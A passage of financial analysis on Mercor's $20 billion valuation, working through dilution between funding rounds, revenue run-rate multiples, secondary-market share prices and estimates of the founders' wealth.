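If Mercor had 100 million shares after the Series C, each was worth $100 at the $10 billion valuation. If the whole $750 million was new capital, those shares were worth $19.25 billion just before the cash came in, or $192.50 each, a 92.5% gain for earlier shareholders. The buyers then received about 3.9 million new shares, which brought the total to $20 billion. If $250 million of that $750 million was a tender, the pre-money valuation was $19.5 billion, or $195 per old share, a 95% gain.

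Forge's price rose 78%, from $713.77 to $1,272.25. Someone who put $100,000 into the Series C had about $178,000 on paper, less than the $200,000 that the headline valuations imply.

The shortfall comes from the other shares Mercor created between the rounds. Dividing each valuation by its share price gives about 14.0 million shares in October 2025 and 15.7 million in August 2026, an increase of 1.7 million. The three new classes of preferred stock account for fewer than 500,000 of the added shares. The rest is probably mostly stock set aside for employees and shares issued to the owners of companies Mercor bought, such as Sepal AI and Deeptune. Issuing shares for staff and acquisitions can be worthwhile, but it dilutes earlier investors just as a new funding round does.

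### The multiple at the close

Sacra estimates that Mercor's gross run rate reached $3 billion at the end of October. Foody gave the same figure in a post on X and reported $250 million in gross sales for the latest month, according to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026). Twelve times $250 million is $3 billion, so this run rate annualises a single month. Sacra doesn't explain its method and may simply be following Foody's figure, so the two should not be treated as independent confirmation.

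The $20 billion valuation is about 6.7 times gross revenue at the $3 billion run rate, down from 10 times at June's $2 billion. If Mercor keeps 30 to 40% of what customers pay, it retains $900 million to $1.2 billion a year, and the valuation is 17 to 22 times that amount. At the second quarter's margin of 33%, the multiple is about 20. On 30 November, Stock Analysis' data page *Mercor Stock* still showed a multiple of 10 because it used June's run rate.

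Foody also wrote that Mercor's customer base had more than doubled, to over 100. That would matter a great deal if the new customers were large, but the count doesn't show their size. If ten labs still supplied 91% of October's revenue, the other 90 or so customers would have spent about $250,000 each that month on average, and losing one big lab would hurt Mercor as much as before.

The price stayed at $20 billion while revenue grew by half, and the simplest explanation is that investors fixed the price in the summer. Those who agreed to the D-1 price in early August were probably looking at a run rate of $2 billion or slightly more, so they paid 9 or 10 times gross revenue. Investors who joined the same round later would normally have paid the same price per share, even if they had seen better sales figures. If so, the later multiple of 6.7 reflects how much Mercor grew between the pricing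 and the announcement, and is very weak evidence of what anyone thought its revenue was worth in November.

The $20 billion valuation already reflected part of that growth. If Mercor had grown steadily towards its forecast of $2.8 billion by December, its run rate would have been about $2.5 billion in October, giving a multiple of 8. Instead, it grew by almost 11% a month from June, compared with the forecast of just under 6%, and passed the year-end target two months early. Only the fall in the multiple from 8 to 6.7 came from sales that beat the forecast.

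Investors may also have become less willing to pay for each dollar of revenue. If they had still valued Mercor at ten times its gross run rate, the company would have been worth $30 billion by November and each D-1 share about $1,900. Prices on the secondary market, where existing holders sell to other investors, were much lower. Nasdaq Private Market estimated $1,045 a share on 23 October, 18% below the D-1 price, and Stock Analysis showed a price of $1,133 from the marketplace Clarity on 30 November, 11% below the D-1 price.

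This is thin evidence. Few shares change hands, sellers need the company's approval, and employees' ordinary shares lack the protections of preferred stock, so some discount is normal. These factors don't explain a 40% discount to $1,900 as easily, which suggests that outside buyers were not applying June's multiple to October's sales. They may have doubted that October's pace would last.

They may also have doubted how much of the new revenue Mercor was keeping, because no margin for October is public. If Mercor had accepted lower fees to win large orders and its margin had fallen to 25%, it would have retained $750 million a year, only 14% more than in June. The valuation would then be 27 times retained revenue, not far below June's 30, and much less of a bargain than it appeared.

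### The founders' fortunes

Forbes estimates that each of the three co-founders owns 21% of Mercor, a stake worth $4.2 billion at the new valuation, up from about $2.2 billion after the Series C. Mercor declined to comment on the estimates, according to *Indian American Mercor founders see fortunes double to $4.2 billion* (Ramesh, 2026).

The calculation is 21% of $20 billion, which may be slightly too high. A fortune of $2.2 billion at the earlier valuation implies a stake of about 22%. Based on Forge's share prices, a founder who neither gained nor sold shares would have been diluted from that stake to 19.6% by August, which would be worth $3.9 billion. The founders may have received new stock since the earlier valuation, or Forbes may have allowed too little for dilution.

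Both figures are paper values, because they apply the price of a small block of preferred stock to a founder's much larger holding, which is probably common stock. At the two secondary prices, 21% of the company would be worth about $3.5 billion or $3.7 billion. Even those values assume that a founder could sell the whole stake without lowering the price, although each stake is worth more than five times the entire Series D. The founders would also owe tax on whatever they sold.

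Foody said the tender was for employees, and nothing public shows whether any founder sold shares in it. A stock market listing would give the founders a much larger pool of buyers, but at the end of November Stock Analysis showed no expected date for one and no further fundraising. The only newer Mercor announcement on the site was OWE-Bench, a public test of AI agents on 26 engineering and research tasks.
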